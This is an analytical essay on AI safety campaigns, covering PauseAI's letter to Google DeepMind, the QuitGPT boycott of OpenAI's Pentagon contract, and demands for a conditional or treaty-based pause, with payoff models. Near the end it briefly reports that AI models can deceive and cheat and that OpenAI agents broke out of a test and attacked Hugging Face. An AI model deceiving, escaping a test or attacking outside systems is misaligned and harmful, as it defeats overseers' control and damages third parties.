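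PauseAI volunteers also emailed their MPs, asking them to sign an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive. When the group published PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) on 29 August, 60 parliamentarians had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The signatories came from more than ten parties and included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The letter repeated the three requests from the protest:

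1. Google DeepMind should define "deployment" clearly and in the ordinary sense, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. It should publish a specific timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models.
3. For each model it releases, it should state which government agencies and independent third parties take part in testing, and exactly when they do so.

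These requests supply much of what the Seoul commitments lack. Under the first, Google would have to count an experimental release as a deployment, and under the third it would have to give names and dates that anyone could look for. The second is looser, because Google could have met it with a timeline that put every report a year after the model's release. None of the requests sets a deadline. They also don't require outside testing, so Google could comply with the third by stating that nobody outside the company had tested a model.

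Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes its statement that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties tested its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The company told TIME that its outside testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with the British institute only after the release on 25 March. Google therefore supplied part of what the third request asked for, but for one model, five months late and through a journalist. It did not promise in either statement to do the same for future models, and it is harder to establish whether the campaign later changed its conduct.

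### Whether Google broke its promises

People who work on AI safety disagreed over whether the letter's interpretation of the commitments was correct. One objection to its complaint about late reporting is that, in the text AGORA reproduces, companies promise to "publicly report" what their models can do, but not by any particular date. The letter's defenders replied that most people would take this as a promise to report in time to be useful, and that a company that meant "within two months" should have said so. It seems reasonable to expect timely reporting from Google, but the text it signed does not include that requirement.

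The complaint under paragraph I is also hard to prove. Google said that it had tested the model before release, and the paragraph does not require outside tests by then as well. According to one invitation to the June protest, Google had pledged testing "with independent third-party evaluators before release", but PauseAI's more careful page about the protest mentions only a promise to consider such evaluators' results as appropriate. Google's admission that the British institute had received the model late makes its conduct look worse, since a government tester can do little to prevent a dangerous release if it sees the model afterwards. But "as appropriate" lets the company decide when outside tests are needed.

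Paragraph VIII gives PauseAI its best argument. The words "if at all" let a company answer that no outsiders took part, but they are hard to read as permission not to answer. Google could object that the paragraph does not call for a separate explanation of each model, and that the April card eventually mentioned outside testers. But the phrase "third party external testers" explains very little about how anyone took part, and it leaves open whether any worked for a government. Paragraph VII lets companies keep sensitive commercial information out of their public reports, but that exception applies to the first six paragraphs, and Google can hardly have considered the testers' names very sensitive if it later gave them to a magazine.

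PauseAI might have had a stronger case if it had used an earlier promise. According to Nolan and Kahn, Google agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report, including the safety evaluations it had carried out, on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. That promise is clearer about which models need a report and what belongs in it, though it also seems to have lacked a deadline. But British parliamentarians were perhaps better placed to complain about commitments that their own government had helped to announce.

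Some critics doubted that the commitments were worth enforcing. They argued that most of the danger comes from companies using powerful models internally before public release, so a report published at release comes too late. They also worried that a release-day deadline would make companies rush their tests. Google was also already publishing more than some of its competitors. For example, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, by the time of the letter, according to TIME.

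The letter's defenders answered that campaigners could hold Google only to promises it had made, and it had made none about internal use. They thought that if Google could ignore an easy promise without consequences, companies would ignore harder ones later. Another argument for demanding a safety report was the information it would provide. Transformer argued in April 2025 that without one, nobody outside Google could know whether the company was behaving sensibly or how much risk it was imposing on society. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise concludes that without more specific and binding commitments, or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether companies' current practices are adequate.

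### Whether a checkable demand is the important one

The main objection to fixing a specific demand first is that campaigners may ask for whatever is easiest to check. Google could have granted all three of the letter's requests and still built a model that nobody could control. A company may also focus on the parts of its work that campaigners inspect. For instance, it might hire well-known testers but give them too little time or access to find anything.

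Campaigners can reply that small victories help them win larger ones. Winning gives volunteers experience, attracts donors and makes the next threat more believable. Lowe's, for instance, conceded quickly to the Rainforest Action Network after Home Depot gave in. But getting a second company to accept a similar demand is easier than getting the first to accept a much larger one.

PauseAI gained something from the Google campaign even without a clear victory. It had found 60 parliamentarians willing to sign a letter about AI safety, and Google had admitted that it gave the British institute the model only after release, arguably a more serious matter than the missing names. The group also used Google's conduct to argue for legislation. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation". PauseAI could have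 cited Google's compliance as a precedent, but it could also use the lack of compliance to show that a law was needed. Being able to use either outcome helps the campaigners, but it gives Google less reason to believe that complying would have ended the pressure.

In February 2026 more than 300 people marched through London to demand that AI companies' chief executives publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026). That was about three times the attendance PauseAI had announced for the Google protest, and the marchers were demanding much more. The turnout is weak evidence that small victories build strength, because several groups organised the march, concern about AI was growing anyway, and Google had never agreed to the earlier protest's requests.

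Small victories may also not build enough strength to win large demands. Halting a training run would cost the imaginary developer a thousand times as much as publishing a test report. Campaigners who were barely strong enough to win the report would have to double their strength ten times to win the halt, unless something else made halting cheaper. Small victories are more likely to lead to medium-sized demands, such as letting outside testers publish their own findings.

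## The case for applying pressure before demands are settled

Campaigners who work out a full demand before they start may lose time they cannot spare. The Rainforest Action Network planned for campaigns of several years even though it already knew what it wanted. If AI campaigners spend two years learning which safeguard works and then campaign for four, the company adopts it in the sixth year. Developers release new models every few months, so they would release many more in the meantime.

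The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued from urgency in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (September 2026), which called for a public boycott because the leading labs have "no serious plan for mitigating the risks". He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence, that is, for making AI far smarter than people reliably do what people want. If the developers don't know how to make such a system safe, outsiders who wait for the answer before applying pressure may still be waiting when the system is built.

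Urgency is a reason to act, but a campaign without a settled demand helps only if the company uses its better knowledge of its own systems to find something useful to do. Suppose four weeks of outside testing would cost the imaginary developer $1.5 billion. Its engineers might know of a $20 million change to how they monitor users that would prevent more of the same misuse, in which case campaigners who insisted on the testing would be asking for a less effective and far more expensive measure. Economists make a similar argument for taxing pollution instead of telling factories which filter to install. But the tax works because inspectors can measure the pollution. Nobody can measure the danger of a model nearly as well, so a company under general pressure may work on whatever the public can see.

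General pressure can also make carelessness more expensive. A precaution that costs k makes financial sense if

k < (p₀ − p₁)L

where p₀ is the chance of a scandal without the precaution, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is what a scandal would cost the company. Suppose that a $10 million precaution would cut the chance from 5% to 3%. If a scandal would cost $200 million, the precaution saves $4 million on average and the company does without it. If campaigners are ready to turn the scandal into a boycott that raises the cost to $800 million, the precaution saves $16 million and the company pays for it. The campaigners need not know that the precaution exists.

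This works best for harms that the public will hear about and that the company will survive. The threat of a boycott does not deter a company from risking a disaster that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to boycott it. The company can also reduce the chance of a scandal by hiding its mistakes, which might be cheaper than avoiding them.

Finally, a campaign gathers supporters who can act once somebody has worked out a demand. A group that starts recruiting only after the science is settled will then need more time to build a mailing list, train volunteers and get to know journalists.

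### Asking for a policy

Procedural demands, such as The Midas Project's call for Cognition to publish a safety policy, are a compromise between waiting for the science to settle and campaigning with no demand. The company can start by writing down what it already does, so even a weak campaign may win that first step.

Outsiders and employees can then use a published policy to hold the company to account. PauseAI could accuse Google of breaking its word only because Google had signed the Seoul commitments. Journalists can compare one company's rules with another's, and an employee who thinks a launch is going ahead too early can cite a rule rather than just a personal concern.

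In return, the campaigners give up control over what the policy contains and how long it lasts. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. The staff had demanded a specific action, but Google wrote the principles itself, and it deleted the weapons ban in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google had since agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models despite another employee protest.

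Campaigners can keep more control by demanding stricter procedures. For instance, they could ask a company to give 60 days' public notice before weakening any rule and to let a named outside body report on whether it follows the rules. The company could still write a weak policy, but it could no longer weaken that policy unnoticed.

### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT began with a complaint about donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fund. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces the movement to a loose coalition of activists who acted after public records showed the donations. The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) dates the movement's growth from the start of January, while Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026) dates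 it from early February.

Copies of QuitGPT's website from before the Pentagon deal list many complaints, including US immigration enforcement's use of a résumé-screening tool that runs on an OpenAI model, users who lose touch with reality after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the environmental effects of data centres. But the campaign set only one condition for ending the boycott. OpenAI's executives had to commit to stopping all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund. QuitGPT later moved this condition from the heading "Stop Buying Elections" to "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism" without changing it. The organisers also hoped to deter other companies, and wrote that they wanted to "make CEOs think twice" before siding with Trump.

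By the end of February the campaign claimed that 700,000 users had pledged to cancel their subscriptions, but Dagens could not verify the figure. Then a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought the campaign many more supporters. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The talks collapsed on 27 February. Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

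OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third against high-stakes automated decisions. But the clauses in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allowed the Pentagon to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". They barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy required human control, and prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Farrant reported that QuitGPT accused Altman of agreeing to "killer robots and mass surveillance".

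On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), from the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower. The daily change had averaged 9% over the previous 30 days. From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls were about three times their earlier daily average.

Uninstalls can quadruple while most users stay. Lee also found that ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but were down only 2% from the previous week, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

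QuitGPT's own totals are harder to interpret because someone who had never used ChatGPT could count as a participant. At the start of March it claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean cancelling a subscription, signing up on its website or sharing a message on social media. Later that week it claimed 2.5 million, again including people who had only shared the news or pledged to stop using the app, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Even if all 2.5 million had been users who left, they would have been less than 0.3% of the 900 million weekly users that FOX 13 reported.

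The organisers later estimated in *Raving Against the Machine* that they had directly caused 200,000 cancellations and reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, which works out to $7,500 per cancellation. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so the estimate holds only if investors value each dollar of yearly sales at about $31. OpenAI had no public share price to check this against. The organisers also put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600%, twice Sensor Tower's one-day figure.

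On Monday 2 March, Altman announced that OpenAI and the Pentagon were adding to the contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework it, and that the two sides had agreed on language but not yet signed it. Altman told his staff that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

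The next day, 40 to 50 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters. They demanded a public, legally binding commitment not to help develop mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* (2026). OpenAI had already announced its concession, so neither this rally nor the 2.5 million claim can explain it.

After the deal, QuitGPT added conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons to its demand about donations. This let the campaign respond to what OpenAI had just done, but it also meant that an OpenAI executive who had given up political donations in February would have faced the boycott again in March. In June the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

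### What OpenAI conceded

The additions concerned only surveillance, although critics had wanted much more.

| What critics wanted | Terms published on 28 February | Additions of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | No "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information" | No "deliberate" surveillance, including with purchased data |
| No fully autonomous weapons | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | No change |
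| The full contract, or a review of it by independent lawyers | Extracts | Further extracts |
| No political donations by executives | Not covered | Not covered |

The clause on purchased data was the most substantial gain. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that Anthropic had sought a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use its technology on unclassified commercial data about Americans, such as records of where they go and what they read online. OpenAI's original terms did not mention such data. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new language "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

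OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had agreed not to use its services in intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) without a new agreement. That would be stricter than the position of Anthropic, which had been willing to let the NSA use its models on some classified material. But Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained this provision (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026). Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

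Other critics objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". US agencies have long collected Americans' data while watching foreigners, which they call incidental. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the qualification was "the get out of jail free card". The digital rights group EFF similarly compared "unconstrained", in the original terms, to what lawyers call "weasel words".

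OpenAI replied that its protection did not depend on the wording alone. It would run the models on its own cloud servers with its own safety filters, and its staff with security clearances would be involved. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract did not allow. These safeguards may matter more than the new clauses, but OpenAI had announced them before the amendment, so they did not result from the weekend's pressure.

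Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify the matter only by releasing the contract. According to Nolan, some OpenAI employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to concerned staff. People who disagreed about what the contract should contain could have supported either of these procedural demands. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said she had no obligation to share the contract's language.

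The boycott had a concrete grievance, although the remedy it sought was vague. People could easily understand that OpenAI had taken a military contract hours after a competitor had lost one on principle, and they could delete an app without studying the contract. OpenAI then chose a concession that probably required it to give up little. It said it already refused to take part in mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon said it had no intention of spying on Americans, so both could accept more explicit wording.

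OpenAI also made its largest change on the issue where its critics had been most specific, which was data bought from brokers. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, had promised more details on that point. Public anger may explain why OpenAI reopened its contract within three days, and the detailed criticism helps explain which words it changed. QuitGPT had been demanding an end to political donations since before the deal, but that demand had no visible effect on the result.

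### Other explanations for the amendment

Anthropic's refusal may have influenced OpenAI more than the boycott did. It showed that a developer could turn down the Pentagon's terms, gave critics a standard for judging OpenAI's contract, and gave angry users an alternative. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reached first place in Apple's US App Store that weekend. But according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Some of the people who switched might have done so anyway.

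OpenAI's own staff were also unhappy. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and Fortune (2026) later put the number at nearly 900. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Altman admitted a mistake to employees before he did so publicly, which suggests he was worried about them, though he might have told them first anyway.

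The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree, since it had just lost Anthropic and wanted a replacement. A QuitGPT spokesperson told The New Arab that it was impossible to say exactly whether the movement had contributed to the rise in uninstalls. There is even less reason to credit the movement with the amendment, which came two days later and had several other possible causes.

### Movements with broad demands or none

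A single contract cannot show whether broad campaigns usually work, but sociologists have compared many such campaigns. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson studied a sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of its supporters, and whether those supporters gained new advantages. About half the groups won new advantages. Gamson called it "preemption" when supporters gained advantages but the opponent never accepted the group. OpenAI's amendment resembles preemption on a small scale, since OpenAI negotiated it with the Pentagon and not with any protesters.

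Gamson found that groups with a single issue succeeded more often than groups with several. Groups that wanted to remove or replace their opponents almost always failed, and a company has little reason to make concessions to people who want to destroy it. Both findings suggest that a campaign like QuitGPT's early one, which had a long list of complaints and talked of pushing OpenAI "over the edge", is less likely to succeed.

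But the number of issues a campaign raises doesn't determine how precise its demands are. "Treat workers fairly" is one issue, yet no employer could say what would satisfy it, while a manifesto might contain twenty exact demands on twenty subjects. Gamson's results therefore support campaigns that focus on one problem and don't try to displace the opponent, but they are much weaker evidence about whether campaigners should settle the details of a demand before they begin.

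Jack Goldstone reanalysed the groups Gamson had studied in *The Weakness of Organization* (1980). He concluded that organisation and tactics made little difference to groups that did not want to displace their opponents, and that success depended heavily on national crises. Gamson disputed this. If Goldstone was right, campaigners have a good reason to start early, because they cannot choose when a crisis comes but can have supporters ready for it. QuitGPT, for example, had been recruiting for weeks before the Pentagon deal.

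Occupy Wall Street, which began in New York in September 2011, never agreed on an official list of demands. Sarah Gaby and Neal Caren, in *The Rise of Inequality* (2016), found that it increased newspaper coverage of inequality. That autumn, more than 300,000 people signed a separate petition asking Bank of America to drop a planned $5 monthly fee for using a debit card, and the bank dropped it. Occupy may have made the bank more nervous, but the petition made a specific demand, and other large banks had already abandoned similar fees.

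Exact demands also fail when a company cannot easily meet them. Since 2021, workers at Google and Amazon have demanded that the companies withdraw from Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, the contract prevents the companies from stopping service because of a boycott, and the dispute remained unresolved in 2024. By contrast, OpenAI could change its contract with the Pentagon over a weekend because the Pentagon was willing to accept the new wording.

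## The case for demanding a pause

PauseAI and Stop the AI Race demand a pause despite its cost to the companies because they doubt that smaller safeguards would be enough. If nobody knows how to make a far more capable system reliably do what people want, outside testers might find a danger that no one can remove. A company could also fully follow its published safety policy and still lose control of its model.

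The other, practical reason is that the public understands "pause" at once, while a capability threshold takes some explaining. PauseAI argues that "a movement needs one clear, defensible demand", and that believing a pause is impossible makes it so, since nobody tries to stop a race they think is unstoppable. The second point is partly right, because executives who expect their rivals to carry on will probably carry on too. But a company may also carry on because it hopes to win, and public confidence in a pause would not change that.

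### Three versions of the demand

"Pause" can mean a halt by one company, a promise by each company to halt if its rivals do, or a treaty between governments.

A company's chief executive and board could order a halt today. For the imaginary developer with $20 billion of yearly sales, stopping for three months would cost about $5 billion, and stopping with no end date would cost far more. The world might gain little in return. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front. Trazzi seems to agree, since he told the July marchers that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop" (Financial Express, 2026). A halt is also hard to check. Outsiders can see whether a company has stopped releasing models but not whether it has stopped training them, and Anthropic considers training runs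 far easier to hide than missile silos.

A chief executive can also grant the conditional version alone, by making a public statement that requires little of the company until its rivals agree. Arranging the pause itself might be harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He presumably means that competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

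Only governments can make a treaty, but it could bind companies that want to keep developing AI, including ones that don't exist yet. Its financial costs would reach well beyond the developers, since roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The leading country would also have to give up its lead, and each side would need a way to inspect the other's data centres. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the US and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, as evidence that countries can verify such agreements, but adds that arrangements like this took decades to build.

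### Why the conditional promise is cheaper

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing even though all might prefer to slow down together. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B. If one halts alone, it loses $5 billion and its rival gains $3 billion from customers who switch. If both halt, each loses $1 billion because its sales come later, but its managers value the lower risk of a disaster at $2 billion, so each comes out $1 billion ahead. The table shows these invented results in billions of dollars, compared with both companies continuing.

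| | B continues | B halts |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +3, B: −5 |
| A halts | A: −5, B: +3 | A: +1, B: +1 |

If B continues, A gets 0 by continuing and loses 5 by halting. If B halts, A gets 3 by continuing and 1 by halting. A therefore continues in either case. B reasons in the same way, so both continue and get 0, when each would have got 1 if both had halted.

If A promises to halt unconditionally, it risks losing $5 billion. If it promises to halt only when B does, it avoids that risk, as long as it can tell what B is doing. The most A can give up is then $2 billion, the difference between +3 and +1. It gives that up only if B would have halted without any promise from A, which is unlikely because halting alone would cost B so much. If A is certain that B will never halt, the promise costs A nothing.

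But two such promises may not produce a pause. If each company has promised to halt once the other has halted, both can continue indefinitely without breaking their word. Stop the AI Race wants every chief executive to commit to pausing if every other major lab "credibly does the same", which could mean either pausing or committing to pause. If a commitment is enough, the pause begins when the last company signs. Trazzi appears to have this in mind, since Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, quotes him as saying that the pause can be enforced "once we have everyone agreeing". If the other labs must stop first, one lab has to pause before the rest, which the promise was supposed to make unnecessary.

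"Credibly" raises a further difficulty, because it does not tell a company how sure it has to be. In the example, A gains $1 billion by halting if B has really stopped, and loses $5 billion if B is secretly carrying on. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B has stopped. Halting is better for A than a race between the two companies only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 5

which means that p must be more than 5/6, or about 83%. With five rivals, if a single cheat could do the same damage and each company decided independently whether to cheat, A would have to be more than 96% sure of each of them. Managers with a greater fear of losing their lead would set the bar higher still, so any company could say that its rivals had not yet convinced it.

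Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Stop the AI Race's one-sentence demand gives only a rough trigger and leaves out the other two. It also doesn't specify which labs count as "major" or whether a company could continue research that doesn't involve training a new model. An early version of Stop the AI Race's page for the March event mentioned independent auditors to ensure compliance, but the final version didn't.

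Other proposals have clearer triggers. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, developers would pause certain research and development when safety tests revealed sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so a company would respond to a test result instead of guessing at a rival's intentions. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that individual researchers pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for some months once enough of their peers across all the frontier labs have signed. Counting signatures is much easier than finding out whether a competitor has a hidden training run, though someone would still have to check that the researchers had stopped.

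### From hunger strikes to a treaty

Two hunger strikes in September 2025 each targeted a single company. Guido Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, held his outside Anthropic in San Francisco, and it lasted 30 days, according to Futurism. Trazzi held his outside Google DeepMind in London. Financial Express reports that he wanted a freeze on AI development, but Stop The AI Race later wrote that he had mainly asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to be open to a conditional pause. Hassabis could have met that request with a single statement, whereas a freeze would have meant stopping much of his company's work.

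On 21 March 2026, Stop the AI Race took the conditional demand to three more chief executives: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Trazzi said nearly 200 people took part and called the event the biggest AI safety protest in US history. Campbell, reporting for a local television station, saw "dozens" outside Anthropic. Anthropic was the first of the three stops, so more people may have joined later.

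Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at the next march, on 11 July. Reporters' figures were at least as high. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, gives no exact number, and *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, in Hindustan Times, takes its figure from the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Financial Express gave the highest estimate, 400. Sloan, who marched, put the crowd in the "low hundreds".

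By then the marchers wanted different things. Trazzi quoted an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that about half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from groups like those that oppose data centres. Some complained about rents, job losses and environmental harm. Financial Express reports a call for companies to restrict all training of new models, with no mention of what rivals did. Trazzi's organisation wanted an international agreement that would include China. Under this proposal, according to Hindustan Times, people could have kept using existing systems while researchers moved from building more powerful models to working on narrower applications and safety.

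In September the campaign turned to local government. Trazzi said his group would ask San Francisco to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city, because Amodei and Altman had both called for government intervention and the federal government had not responded. Even if the city had the power to do this, the companies could have trained their models elsewhere. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reported "dozens" of marchers on 17 September.

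The nonprofit Irreplaceable organised the "Freeze AI Now" rallies on 20 October across 50 cities and college campuses. Stop the AI Race did not organise them, but one of its organisers, Max Blair, spoke at the rally outside OpenAI. KQED reports that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August to press for federal legislation. The San Francisco rally drew about two dozen people, and one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

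The people who gathered outside OpenAI in November called for a US-China treaty, and PauseAI made similar requests. Its global chief executive, Fournes, suggested that Trump negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping and that Britain host a summit to arrange one. He also wanted other governments to act within their own borders and press the US to join.

In just over a year, the main demand had grown from a statement by one chief executive to an agreement between two superpowers. The payoff table suggests a good reason for the change, since a government can force A and B to halt together without either having to trust the other. But the campaigners also gave up a target that could easily have agreed to their demand. Meanwhile, some politicians were shifting responsibility to the companies. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three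 state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a pacing framework among themselves.

### What the companies offered

Hassabis gave the campaign its earliest encouraging answer. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause, and he replied, "I think so." This is close to the conditional demand, but he said it in an interview and did not promise anything. Google owns Google DeepMind, so Hassabis might also need Google's approval to keep such a promise. According to Stop The AI Race, Amodei said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race.

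Anthropic came closer in June. It wrote that if there were systems for verifying a pause, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Sloan thought the statement kept the spirit of the protesters' demand despite the extra clauses. Trazzi objected that expecting to do something is not committing to do it. He has a point, and the other qualifications matter at least as much. Anthropic could satisfy the sentence by slowing down slightly, and it would not have to do anything until somebody builds the verification systems.

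Some outsiders also doubted the company's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before. This doesn't show that the offer was insincere, but Chinese labs would have to believe it before they stopped, so such suspicion makes the "credibly" condition harder to meet.

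The statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. Its signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list by akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 employees of AI companies on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, gives 1,224 a day later and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies.

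This would help with the part of a pause that campaigners have left vague. But Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that "they don't want a pause". Dean Ball, one of the signatories, said in a comment reproduced in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", which people who marched for a halt would be unlikely to see as a concession.

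Amodei went further in his September essay, writing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
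3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, resident evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also supported Amodei, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Resident evaluators would help the campaigners by making a pause easier to verify. But the step is not itself a pause, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

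He also argued that a pause would give researchers time to study today's models. Because these models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. PauseAI could use his current argument to support a full halt, as long as researchers could still experiment on existing models.

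By November Amodei had ruled that out. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while proposing laws that would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He gave three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason would not apply if China verifiably stopped too, but the other two still would, so it is unclear whether he still stands by what his company wrote in June. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asked him to state whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Zvi also complained that evaluators were not getting the full access that the companies had promised.

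Governments offered the campaigners less. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The White House did take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei praised.

None of these replies should be credited to the marches, because other events would probably have worried the companies even if nobody had marched. Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in September: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The July incident also came shortly before the employees' statement, and it led OpenAI to pause some of its own training.

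### Whether a pause is too much to ask

If campaigners will accept only a pause, a company that refuses to pause has little reason to make a smaller concession, such as letting in outside evaluators, because the marches would continue anyway. The campaigners may therefore lose a safeguard they could have won.

Campaigners could also win the wrong kind of pause. *We're not ready*, an older essay, warns that rules with many loopholes might lead the people most worried about AI to stop developing it while less worried people raced ahead. It also warns that if the public came to feel that pause advocates had "cried wolf", progress could become much faster than it would otherwise have been. The risk of less cautious developers pulling ahead is greatest if one cautious company halts alone. Demanding that a company pause only if its rivals do guards against this, provided the company can tell whether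 they are cheating.

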